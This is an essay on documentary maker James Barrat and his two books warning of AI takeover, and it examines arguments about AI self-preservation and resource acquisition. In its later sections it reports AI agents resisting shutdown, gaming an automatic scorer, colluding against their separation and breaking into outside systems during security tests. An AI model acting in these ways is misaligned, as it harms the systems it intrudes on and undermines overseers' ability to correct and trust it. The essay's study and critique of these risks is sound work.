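# James Barrat: From Documentary Filmmaker to Author on AI Risk

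## Barrat's films and his 2000 interview with Arthur C. Clarke

James Rodman Barrat (born 1960) is an American documentary filmmaker, author and speaker. Most of his films are television documentaries about archaeology, history and science, many of them for National Geographic and PBS. Outside television, he is known mainly for two books on artificial intelligence (AI), *Our Final Invention* (2013) and *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which warn that AI could escape human control and destroy its makers. He came to the subject as an interviewer and openly credits the people he interviewed and read. In *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a conversation for the public broadcaster WXXI, he said that he had originated some of the ideas in his books, but not most.

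In 2000, while working on a film for a cable channel, Barrat interviewed the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who told him that intelligent machines would eventually become dominant. The interview connects Barrat's film work to his later writing on AI risk. He has retold the conversation for more than a decade, and his wording has varied.

### From stage plays to National Geographic

Barrat earned a philosophy degree from Davidson College in North Carolina in 1983. He had two plays staged in his twenties, and his first job in broadcasting was writing documentary scripts for National Geographic Television. Danaylov (2013) calls writing Barrat's "first love" in the introduction to a podcast interview, *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*.

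The fullest list of Barrat's early credits is in *James Barrat*, a biography published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that has him on its advisory board. He scripted many episodes of *Explorer*, National Geographic's long-running documentary series. He later produced films of an hour or less for several series on the National Geographic Channel, including *Taboo*, *Snake Wranglers* and *Treasure Seekers*. He was also senior writer and producer on series about European castles and the world's palaces for TLC, then The Learning Channel, and he wrote and directed *Intrigue in Istanbul* for the Discovery Channel. For a series on UNESCO's World Heritage sites, he made films about the Great Wall, the Forbidden City, Beijing's Summer Palace and the caves where archaeologists found Peking Man. In 2004 he created the pilot for the History Channel's *Digging for the Truth*. In all, he has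 made dozens of documentaries and worked in more than seventy countries.

The work on that list gave him long practice at interviewing specialists and explaining their subjects to newcomers, although none of it points towards computers. Scientific American's review of his first AI book, *Our Final Invention*, credits his years in documentaries for the "personal touch" of the prose. It describes the book as a tour of interviews with his own commentary in between, which is also how a television documentary is often structured.

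### The films of 2005 to 2010

His best-known film is probably *The Gospel of Judas*, which the National Geographic Channel showed in April 2006. It is about an early Christian text that scholars had known only by reputation until a damaged Coptic manuscript turned up in Egypt. In the text, Judas Iscariot hands Jesus over because Jesus asked him to. Barrat directed and produced the film, but biographies differ on whether he wrote or co-wrote it.

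The year before, PBS had shown his *Lost Treasures of Afghanistan*, another National Geographic production. He followed it with *Inside Jerusalem's Holiest*, about the Noble Sanctuary, the Muslim holy site that contains the Dome of the Rock. According to the Lifeboat biography, no film crew had got as far inside. He then went back to Israel for *Herod's Lost Tomb*, which he co-wrote and produced. The archaeologist Ehud Netzer had found what he identified as the burial place of Herod the Great, king of Judea under the Romans. National Geographic built a multimedia project around the discovery that included Barrat's film.

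Sources give different dates for these films. Lifeboat Foundation dates the Jerusalem film to 2007 and the Herod film to 2008, while *James Barrat*, the page of his speaking agency, Macmillan Speakers, gives 2008 and 2010. For *Herod's Lost Tomb*, 2008 is much more likely, since Netzer announced his find in 2007 and a broadcaster would hardly have waited three years to cover it.

Barrat produced and directed *Extreme Cave Diving* for National Geographic Television and *NOVA*, the PBS science series. The film is about the science of the blue holes of the Bahamas, deep flooded caves that researchers can reach only by a kind of diving that regularly kills people. The biographies date it to either 2009 or 2010, most likely because he made it in 2009 and PBS showed it in 2010. An article he wrote for *NOVA*'s website, "Risking It All for Science", appeared on 1 February 2010.

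The audience figures for Barrat's films warrant more caution than the dates. The Lifeboat Foundation biography credits *The Gospel of Judas* with ratings records for the National Geographic Channel at home and abroad, and *Extreme Cave Diving* with six million viewers on PBS. The agency claims more broadly that his films set records for National Geographic, Discovery, PBS and others. Danaylov repeats the claim about *Judas* in nearly the same words as the Lifeboat page, so the two almost certainly draw on the same text and count as one source. None of these pages cites a broadcaster's numbers. The films may well have done as well as the biographies claim, but "ratings records" is a publicity phrase that doesn't specify the record, the time slot or the basis for comparison.

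### Filmmaking after the first book

Barrat kept making films after his book on AI, *Our Final Invention*, appeared in 2013. In 2014 he wrote, produced and directed *Rise of the Black Pharaohs*, a National Geographic film about the Nubian kings from what is now Sudan who conquered Egypt and ruled it as pharaohs. In 2015 he produced *Rise: The Promise of My Brother's Keeper*, a film about Barack Obama's programme for boys and young men of colour. The Discovery Channel and the Oprah Winfrey Network broadcast it at the same time.

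Barrat then made *Spillover: Zika, Ebola & Beyond* (2016) for PBS, about viruses that jump from animals to people. The ReSee Movies database entry *James Barrat* lists him as the film's writer, director and narrator, though actors often narrated his films. The subject is closer to his AI writing than that of any of his earlier films, since it too concerns a hazard that builds unnoticed and spreads faster than institutions react.

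*Facing Suicide* (2022), a ninety-minute documentary for PBS, is the largest of the later films. It combines the stories of people who have survived suicide attempts or lost relatives to suicide with the work of scientists trying to understand and prevent it. Penguin Random House published a companion book in September 2024, and its author page, *James Barrat*, describes him as the journalist and filmmaker behind the PBS film. His second AI book came out a year later, on 2 September 2025, so he must have been working on suicide prevention and machine intelligence at the same time for a while.

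### Which film took him to Clarke?

Barrat described the assignment in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, an interview he gave Smithsonian magazine when his first AI book was new. He said that in 2000 he interviewed three people for a TLC film about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, both the novel and the film. In that 1968 story by Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick, HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills members of its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. The interviews were partly about HAL and whether real computers might turn malevolent.

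Barrat did not name the TLC film. The best candidate is the *Great Books* episode on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which covered Clarke's collaboration with Kubrick and featured commentary from Clarke and both of the other people Barrat says he interviewed. *Great Books* was a series from the news anchor Walter Cronkite's production company, and each hour covered one famous book. Barrat certainly worked on the series. He wrote and produced an episode on Franz Kafka's story of a salesman who wakes up as an insect, which TLC first showed in 2002 and which was later released on video as *Metamorphosis* (Barrat, 2004). The actor Jeff Goldblum narrated it.

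The date and the producer's credit fit less well. TV Guide dates the *Great Books* episode to 20 June 2006, six years after the interviews, and the credited producer is Dale Minor, who made many of the series' episodes. Perhaps TLC held the programme back, and perhaps Barrat shot interviews for a film that a colleague finished. The channel, the subject and all three interviewees match, so this is very probably the same film.

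Barrat's interview with Clarke was not for *2001: HAL's Legacy*, a 2001 PBS documentary that also featured Clarke and also asked whether anyone could build HAL. David Stork, a computer scientist who had edited a book on the same question, created and wrote that documentary, and TCM's long credit list for it does not include Barrat.

### Three answers about intelligent machines

Barrat's first interviewee was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had become the best-known prophet of the "singularity", a coming period in which technology changes too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil expected machines to match and then surpass human intelligence, and he expected this to go well. He told Barrat there would be no "alien invasion of robots coming over the hill", because people would make the machines. The quotation comes from a promotional text by Barrat that a blog reposted as *OUR FINAL INVENTION*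 (2016). Barrat gave Smithsonian magazine a longer version of Kurzweil's view, in which people would reprogram their cells against disease and ageing, add computer implants to their brains, and eventually move their minds into something more durable than their bodies. Superintelligent machines would then be partly human, and therefore safe.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, was also optimistic, for a simpler reason. He insisted that robots with advanced AI would be allies.

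Clarke spoke to Barrat at his home in Sri Lanka and disagreed with both. He expected machines to dominate humanity sooner or later and told Barrat that "intelligence will win out". Barrat recalled in the *Smithsonian* interview that Clarke expected people to compete with superintelligent machines for survival and lose, though Clarke was not specific about how.

All three men assumed the machines were coming, but they disagreed about whose side the machines would be on. Kurzweil said there would be no sides because humans and machines would merge, while Brooks thought the machines would be on our side. Clarke's reply was probably memorable because it rested on a general observation that the cleverest party tends to get its way, even without malice or a malfunction like HAL's. Barrat said the reply went against everything he had thought about AI.

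But Clarke's answer, as Barrat recounts it, does not explain why an intelligent machine would compete with humans at all. Humans dominate other animals partly because they are cleverer, but also because evolution made them want land, food and safety. A machine could be brilliant and want nothing that people need. Barrat later found an explanation in other people's work, and it became central to his first book.

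Barrat also developed a reply to Kurzweil. He told Smithsonian magazine that merging with machines would not make superintelligence safe, because humans are not reliably safe themselves and nobody knows how a large boost in intelligence would affect a person's ethics. He said it might act as an "aggression multiplier". This is a good reply to Kurzweil, but it also counts slightly against Clarke, since Barrat added that machines lack the biological basis for aggression that people have.

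### The terms behind the argument

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

The *intelligence explosion* is a route from the first to the second proposed by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat every human at such tasks would also be the best designer of machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human ability would soon be far behind. The first such machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The title of Barrat's first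 book echoes that remark, and the book, excerpted in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, gives the idea its own chapter. His later summary in Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion* starts the loop a little earlier than Good did, with a machine only as smart as a human. That is a stronger claim, because a machine no better than its designers has no obvious head start on them, apart from speed and the ease of running many copies.

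*Alignment* means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to fit what humans want, which is roughly the problem Good's "provided that" refers to. When the host of the WXXI programme asked Barrat in 2026 what alignment meant to him, he said that people should not create something they then have to compete with for resources. This is Clarke's worry in newer vocabulary. It is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment, because an AI system could avoid competing with people for resources and still be misaligned, for instance by misleading the people who use it.

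### What did Clarke actually say?

According to Barrat, Clarke told him that humans "steer the future" because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, not the fastest or the strongest, and that once they share the planet with something more intelligent, that thing will do the steering. Barrat gave this account in a 2025 piece for Next Big Idea Club and again on WXXI in May 2026, both times saying that Clarke had told him this in person.

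Barrat used almost the same sentences in his *Smithsonian* interview, but without mentioning Clarke. Asked for a moment when he knew the subject was big, he gave the line about steering the future as an idea he had come to understand. He said that when he understood it, he felt he was writing about the most important question of our time. That puts the moment in the years when he was working on the book, long after the trip to Sri Lanka. Earlier in the interview he had summarised what Clarke told him, but did not include the line.

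Other versions suggest the same thing. The blog text attributes to Clarke the two short quotations about machines dominating mankind and intelligence winning out, then says in Barrat's own voice that intelligence is what lets humans dominate the Earth. An older Macmillan Speakers biography quotes Clarke as saying "Intelligence will win out" and then "We'll lose the race with intelligent machines." The agency's current page presents the idea about steering the future as Barrat's own contention.

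"Intelligence will win out" is the line Clarke is most likely to have said. The longer line seems to be Barrat's explanation of it, which came to be attributed to Clarke after years of lectures and interviews. Clarke may also have said both, with Barrat at first not crediting him for the longer one. Clarke died in 2008, and only the unedited footage could settle the question.

Even if this is a misattribution, Clarke plainly held the view, at least about the long run. In a clip from NOVA, he says that people are "creating our own successors", though he calls the most complex computers of the day "high-speed morons".

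The retellings also differ on how quickly the interview changed Barrat's mind. Danaylov wrote that it completely transformed his views and made him write the book. In the *Smithsonian* version, Clarke's answer led him to start interviewing AI experts. But on WXXI, Barrat recalled that around 2009 or 2010 he had begun a rather celebratory book, influenced by Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and the idea that the internet might be turning into a kind of giant brain. Clarke's prediction was one of the "pockets of turbulence" he kept hitting as he worked on it.

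The last account is the easiest to believe because it is the least tidy. Barrat started the book nine or ten years after the interview, and in between he made films about Judas, Herod, Jerusalem and the caves of the Bahamas. In 2026 he still cited Kurzweil's point that machine capability grows exponentially while the human brain stays the same, but he no longer found Kurzweil's view reassuring. He told WXXI that people who compare AI to an invasion by an alien race "have it exactly right".

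## Our Final Invention (2013): its argument, reception and forecasts

Besides Clarke's prediction, a pattern in lectures by AI experts turned Barrat away from his admiring book about the internet. A speaker would talk for 45 or 50 minutes and then, in the last five, add that AI might create problems nobody could control, and might even destroy humanity. Barrat called this the "five minute problem". He told WXXI that a technology with that prospect seemed worth writing about, so he wrote about the risks instead.

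Barrat spent two years writing *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. At a book event in 2013, he called those years among the most enjoyable and most harrowing of his life, saying he had gone looking for a fish and found a whale. Thomas Dunne Books published the book in the United States on 1 October 2013. According to The Bookseller, a trade magazine, Quercus bought the British rights and rushed out the first British edition for 20 July 2023, with a new preface. In it, Barrat wrote that he was glad so many researchers had joined in the warnings, but that he was still frightened because companies had since released powerful systems to the public with little restraint.

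### The argument

Barrat summarized his argument for Smithsonian magazine. He said machines already outperformed people at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, navigation and many other tasks, and would eventually outperform them at AI research too. They could then improve themselves very quickly, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Such a machine would still have the goal its makers gave it, perhaps exploring space or picking stocks. But nearly every goal takes energy or money, and a machine can't achieve its goal if someone unplugs it. Barrat therefore expected the machine to gather resources and resist shutdown, and to "beg, borrow, steal and worse" along the way. His argument gives a reason for machines to compete with people, which Clarke's prediction lacked.

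Barrat did not think people could control such a machine, because they could not foresee what it would do. Science News's review of *Our Final Invention* quoted his claim that computers with human-level intelligence would "likely be unpredictable and inscrutable all of the time". Yet the previous step in his argument predicts quite a lot about them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) offered a way to reconcile the two claims in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Someone facing a much stronger chess program cannot guess its next move but can be confident that it will win. Similarly, people might fail to guess a superintelligent machine's plans and still expect it to keep itself running and collect resources.

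A superintelligent machine could harm humans without having any feelings about them. In the first chapter of *Our Final Invention*, Barrat points out that people plough up the dens of field mice without hating mice. Such a machine could likewise find another use for the molecules in human bodies.

He therefore warned against thinking of the machines as characters. He wrote that a hurricane isn't trying to kill anyone "any more than it's trying to make sandwiches", and he thought it equally irrational to expect a machine to love its makers. It would feel no gratitude unless someone had programmed it to. Barrat doesn't always follow his own advice, and sometimes describes AI as a villain even though his argument doesn't need one. He told Smithsonian magazine that machines without ethics would be "super-intelligent psychopaths", and by 2026 he was calling AI "a hungry beast".

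The same chapter discusses the best-known proposal for keeping robots safe, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Barrat replied that Asimov was making plots, not solving safety problems, and that the words are too vague to program. It is unclear what counts as an injury, or as a "robot" or a "human" once people have brain implants. He added that a criminal could trick an obedient robot into murder by asking it to put a little dimethylmercury in Charlie's shampoo, if the robot didn't know that the substance is a neurotoxin. The shampoo example has dated, since current chatbots know a good deal of chemistry, but the complaint about vagueness has held up better. Asimov's third law also reads oddly beside the rest of the book, because Asimov assumed that engineers would have to build in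 self-protection, whereas Barrat expected it to emerge without anyone designing it.

When Smithsonian magazine asked what was new in his thinking, Barrat pointed to his separate claim that people would misuse AI long before AGI arrived. He cited the US National Security Agency, which he said had built data-mining tools too powerful for it to use responsibly, and the battlefield robots that he said 56 nations were developing. He also expected accidents and crime. This claim is the easiest part of the book to accept because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or any theory of machines' goals. It was also less new than he suggested, since many people in 2013 were already worried about surveillance and armed drones.

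### Did Omohundro prove it?

Barrat credits others with the core of the argument. The book has about thirty pages of endnotes, and he names Good, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro among the founders of the field. He also credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Barrat likes to quote Yudkowsky's line about indifference, that an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Barrat told WXXI that he himself had "put the curve on the ball". He added the claim about misuse, the interviews, and an account of the commercial and military money behind AI.

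The most important idea Barrat borrowed was Omohundro's *basic AI drives*, aims such as self-protection and acquiring resources that would help a capable AI reach almost any goal. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper published in a conference volume the next year, that advanced AI systems of any design would have these drives "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2026 Barrat told WXXI listeners that Omohundro had "proved mathematically" that AI will covet resources and will not want anyone to turn it off.

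In the talk that accompanied the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is playing chess. He began with the expected utility theorem from economics. Roughly, according to the theorem, an agent's choices leave it open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it gives every outcome a number for how good it is, weights each number by how likely the outcome is, and picks the action with the highest total. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle, spending time and fuel and ending up no better off. Omohundro reasoned that a self-improving machine would look for such flaws in itself and remove them.

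The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but does not specify what they are, so an agent that valued its own shutdown could satisfy it. Omohundro derived the drives from a further step: a robot that is off can't play chess, so a chess robot has a reason to stay on. He wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic. The argument is good, but Omohundro allowed for exceptions elsewhere in the theory, describing three unusual cases in which a system would want to change its own goals.

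Barrat may have been thinking of a companion paper, Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which relies more on economics and lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. That would explain why he told WXXI that AI "will be ingenious".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at MIRI, described Omohundro's arguments as "primarily philosophical" and tried to formalize them mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a goal that depends on the final state of some or all of them. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. Extra resources never hurt the agent because they can only widen its choice of actions. The agent will therefore tend to collect them even from a region it does not care about, such as one where people live, unless its goal gives it a specific reason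 not to. It will trade with others only while it gains more by trading than by force. They called the theorems "not mathematically difficult" and claimed only that the results hold to the extent that such simple models apply to reality.

The main dispute is over how far Omohundro's drives apply. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) separated the weak claim that AI systems *could* develop the drives from the strong claim that they very likely *would*. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, but thought the strong one needed assumptions that Omohundro had not defended. People are a partial counterexample, since many intelligent people turn down power and make no effort to become more rational. People also have inconsistent preferences without endlessly losing money because of them, so the pressure on a machine to become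 perfectly consistent might be weak too.

More recent work reaches much the same conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a system has reason to protect itself only if staying on serves its goal better than stopping would. This may not hold when the task is finished or another system can take over. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the argument needs substantial extra assumptions before it supports fears of a catastrophe. This matters for Barrat because he writes in his first chapter that extinction is "not just possible, but likely" unless people prepare. Omohundro's argument supports the claim that extinction is possible, but whether it is likely depends on how engineers build and train the machines.

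### Reviews and objections

Reviewers mostly liked the book, although several of those who praised it most were close to the subject. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed *Our Final Invention* on Scientific American's guest blog and recommended it as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he found "dangerously optimistic". He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He thought the book spent too little space, only about half a chapter, on what people could do about the danger, and he was less sure than Barrat that trouble was coming. Baum acknowledged that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, but he thought even a small chance of one deserved serious attention.

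Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was more sceptical in the New Yorker that October. He questioned whether every sufficiently complex, goal-driven system would really try to preserve itself and acquire resources, and noted that the AI of the day showed no such drives. He conceded that machines' goals could change as they got smarter, and that Barrat was right to raise the question. His was the objection to take seriously in 2013, because it challenged the premise on which Barrat's argument most depends. The Science News reviewer called the book "thoughtful" but took Barrat to be saying that machines would become self-aware and lose interest in human control. Omohundro's chess robot, however, needs only a goal and the ability to plan, not self-awareness in that sense.

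The journalist Matt Miller devoted a podcast episode to *Our Final Invention* and told listeners that if they read one book about the scary choices ahead, it should be this one. The cover of the British edition carries nearly the same sentence, credited to the Washington Post, where Miller had a column. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, which features heavily in the book, thought nobody had written a better book about the century's biggest problem. The Huffington Post included it among its definitive tech books of 2013. In December 2014, Time magazine listed Barrat as one of five very smart people who thought AI could bring the apocalypse, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Musk named the book as one of five that everyone should read about the future.

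Barrat expected the main resistance to come from Kurzweil, who hoped that merging with AI would keep people safe, an idea Barrat had already rejected. Kurzweil's record gives his optimism some weight, though less than he would claim. Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers to check 172 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book that had inspired Barrat's abandoned celebration. Of the volunteers' verdicts, 42 per cent were true or weakly true, which the researchers thought impressive for such specific predictions. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself gave him scores like 102 out of 108. His hope for a merger looks weaker because AI has developed much faster than the implants that were supposed to join people to it.

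Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, made a blunter objection in October 2026. In an interview with Claire Lehmann, which Lehmann published as *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), he described a public fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up, and called it "complete and absolute nonsense". This is a fair criticism of a lot of media coverage but not of Barrat's book, whose first chapter rejects the same picture. An answer to Barrat would have to show that a capable system can pursue a goal without treating people as obstacles or raw material. Kaplan partly agrees with Barrat. He thinks AI agents, which act rather than just talk, are a more serious matter than chatbots, and he wants the public debate to focus on near-term risks such as cybersecurity, which is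 close to Barrat's claim about misuse.

### The forecasts against events

Barrat asked Smithsonian magazine's readers to imagine that "in as little as a decade" half a dozen companies and nations would have computers that rivalled or surpassed human intelligence. This was the early end of a range that, according to the Science News review, extended to mid-century. Nobody had built AGI when the decade ended around the end of 2023, and Barrat said in May 2026 that nobody had built it yet. The early date was wrong, though by less than most AI researchers of 2013 would have guessed. In the security incidents that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reviewed in 2026, single models worked on difficult break-ins for between 10 and 34 hours without help, and AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Barrat shouldn't get too much credit for coming close, because Armstrong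 and colleagues found that experts predict AI's arrival no better than anyone else, and that predictions vary so widely that some were bound to be nearly right.

Barrat says he was wrong about who would build AGI first. He told WXXI that he had expected the NSA or another part of government to build it before any private company, because the NSA had a secret budget of $50 billion and most of today's leading companies did not yet exist. (All US intelligence agencies together had a budget of roughly that size, and the NSA received about a fifth of it.) But he may be too hard on himself, because he was right about the motive and one of the companies. When the book was new, he told Smithsonian magazine that profit was the main motive for the race and that AGI was "job number one" for Google and IBM as well as for the NSA and the Pentagon's research agency.

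The forecast about drives is harder to judge. Barrat told WXXI that experiments by Anthropic and others have shown AI with all the traits Omohundro described. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found some support for this when models from several companies resisted shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the rates differed considerably between companies, with xAI's Grok 4 resisting most, and infers that the behaviour comes from particular training choices. That inference fits poorly with a theory about AI "of any design", although Omohundro allowed for exceptions with the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted". The researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested a simpler explanation, that the models were just coping with conflicting instructions, as *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

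In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they were generally inclined to help one another.

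That is not self-protection. Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. They often gave up little by doing so, since the agents recruiting them looked for those with little of their budget left. The sacrifice also fits the exception in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that a system has little reason to keep going if others can carry on its work. The nearest match in Omohundro's talk is a different passage, about a chess robot that is told to maximise the number in its win counter and so raises the number instead of playing chess.

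That September, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. It faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop.

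Both reviews support Omohundro's prediction of resource acquisition more than his prediction of self-protection. The OpenAI agents collected login credentials and administrator access, and one Claude model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed. The models sought these resources as means to an end, as he said they would, but only on the scale of a single task. Neither incident tested how a model reacts when someone tries to switch it off, so they can't rule out a drive to survive.

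The agents' behaviour fits Barrat's field mice example better than his talk of psychopaths, because they had nothing against Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because it would help with the scorer.

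## The Intelligence Explosion (2025): Barrat's second book on AI

In 2013 Barrat warned about machines that nobody had built. By the time he wrote his second book on AI, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, so he could start from products his readers knew. St. Martin's Press published *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything* on 2 September 2025, according to Macmillan Speakers, part of the same publishing group. Kirkus Reviews gives 16 September, which was probably an earlier planned release date. The hardcover has 327 numbered pages, including 37 pages of notes, and Barrat read the audiobook himself. The bookseller Books-A-Million lists a paperback for December 2026.

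The chapter list in East Carolina University's library catalogue outlines the book's structure. It opens with two chapters on the harms of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code. Two chapters called "Under the hood" explain how these systems work and why they fail, and "Generative AI on trial" covers court disputes over them. The intelligence explosion comes only after these, in three chapters followed by one on alignment. Four more chapters, including "How will you spend your money when you're dead?", precede the epilogue.

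### From chatbots to superintelligence

Barrat set out his main claims in *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary he recorded for Next Big Idea Club. He calls generative AI a black box because people can see what goes into a model and what comes out, but even its designers can't explain what happens in between. This is because companies train the models instead of writing rules for answering questions. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output looks right, and the numbers have no labels explaining what they do. Barrat overstates the point a little, since researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, though not nearly enough to predict its behaviour in general.

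Models also generate false statements that sound confident, which researchers call hallucination. In Barrat's hypothetical example, someone asks about an academic paper and the model produces a citation to a 2019 study by Dr Leah Wolfe of Stanford, in volume 12, issue 4 of the *Journal of Cognitive Enhancement*. The study supposedly found that 73 per cent of people who eat chocolate daily have improved memory function. Stanford has no Dr Wolfe, and the study and the percentage are made up. A language model can produce such a citation because citations have a regular form and it has learned what usually fills each part, whether or not the paper exists. Readers take the precise figure and issue number as signs that somebody looked them up. The journal is real, but its first volume came out in 2017, so it could hardly have reached volume 12 by 2019.

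Barrat next claims that bigger models pick up skills nobody programmed, such as translation and writing code, which he calls emergent properties. These skills are less mysterious than he makes them sound, because the training text contained plenty of translations and code. But developers have often failed to predict which skills a larger model would have, and his argument depends on that unpredictability. He reasons that if today's models surprise their makers, AGI will surprise them more.

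Companies press on because whoever builds AGI first could dominate whole industries and set the rules for everyone else, and governments want it for national security. Barrat then describes how Good's loop of self-improvement could lead to a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than people, a phrase Publishers Weekly quotes from the book. Such a machine might cure diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also follow a badly worded goal literally, for example by killing all humans when told to eliminate cancer. Barrat also retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is asked to make paperclips and turns all the matter in the universe into them.

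In the first half of the book, Barrat complains that AI is unreliable, and in the second he fears that it will become extremely capable. These concerns are in tension, because a chatbot that invents studies about chocolate isn't obviously a step toward a system that could take over the world. They fit together best as an argument about control. If a company tries hard to stop its model from making up citations and fails, it has little reason to trust that it can give a far stronger system exactly the goals it intends. Hallucination is therefore evidence about alignment, but not evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen.

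### Jobs, surveillance and weapons

One of the explosion chapters is subtitled "two roads to ignition", and in an excerpt from the book Barrat describes a slow route. Peter Park, a cognitive scientist who works on AI safety, told him that the big technology companies want to "reduce the economic leverage of humans to zero". In Barrat's account, people lose their jobs, then their money, and with it their influence over lobbyists and politicians. The argument applies even to AI without a drive to survive, as long as it does most paid work more cheaply than people do, which is close to the goal in OpenAI's charter.

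Barrat's supporting figures are weaker than his argument. He cites 260,000 technology jobs lost in 2023 as a sign that the AI revolution had begun to put people out of work, but those layoffs followed a pandemic hiring spree and a sharp rise in interest rates. He cites a warning from Goldman Sachs economists that generative AI could remove or drastically affect up to 300 million jobs, then uses a poll by the staffing firm Adecco to suggest that this could happen within five years. In the poll, 41 per cent of executives expected AI to reduce their workforces over that period, but that percentage doesn't show how many jobs would be lost. The Brookings Institution forecast he quotes is that AI will create slightly more American jobs by 2030 than it displaces. According to the audiobook's packaging, from Playaway (2025), only about 5 per cent of US businesses use AI, because they know its failings,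 but if so few were using it, AI can't yet have replaced very many workers.

Barrat uses current examples of state power. He writes that surveillance systems track tens of millions of people in Xinjiang, in western China, and monitor crossings at the US-Mexico border, and that in Gaza they are turning into weapons systems. The audiobook's packaging uses much stronger language, including the accusation that the Israeli military uses AI surveillance "to facilitate genocide", and adds India to the list of countries with repressive surveillance. The publisher's description in the library catalogue mentions none of these places.

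He also fears that AI-controlled weapons could escalate a conflict before anyone could step in. He cites as a precedent the flash crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms bought and sold shares faster than people could follow. Most share prices recovered within the hour, but recovering from a war would take longer.

### The experts

The publisher advertises interviews with AI pioneers, and Park's remarks appear to come from one. Barrat also quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, as saying of generative AI that "we have absolutely no idea how it works". Some of the other quotations come from interviews Barrat did not conduct. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a television presenter that AI tools were "fundamentally labor replacing". Nate Soares of MIRI, who had helped formalize Omohundro's argument about resources, told the Guardian that his friends'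 children might never grow up.

The most interesting case is Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who argued in a public debate in 2023 that AI does not pose an existential threat. Barrat quotes her view that physical interaction with the world is a fundamental part of intelligence. He takes this to describe AI's next step, because newer models take in images, video and sensor data as well as words, whereas sceptics usually offer it as a reason to think AGI is far off. He may be right, but he doesn't mention in the excerpt that Mitchell disagrees with him about where AI is heading.

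### What changed after 2013

"The intelligence explosion" was the title of only one of the sixteen chapters in *Our Final Invention*, and another, "Four basic drives", covered Omohundro's theory. That book opened with "The busy child", about an imagined superintelligence trying to escape from its makers. The second book opens with products on sale and spends much of the space before it reaches the intelligence explosion on present harms. This makes it easier to check, because a reader in 2025 could open a chatbot and ask it for a study about chocolate. In 2013, readers could only judge whether Barrat's reasoning about future machines was sound.

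Barrat had expected a government agency to build AGI first, but by 2025 his chief culprits were OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He accuses them of cutting safety staff to pay for product development, and reports that Microsoft fired its whole ethical AI team. Microsoft did keep a separate office for responsible AI. Barrat had also become gloomier. His first book called extinction likely unless people prepared for it. In the second, according to Publishers Weekly, he promises "some hope in these pages but not much" and says he doesn't think humanity will survive.

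### Reviews

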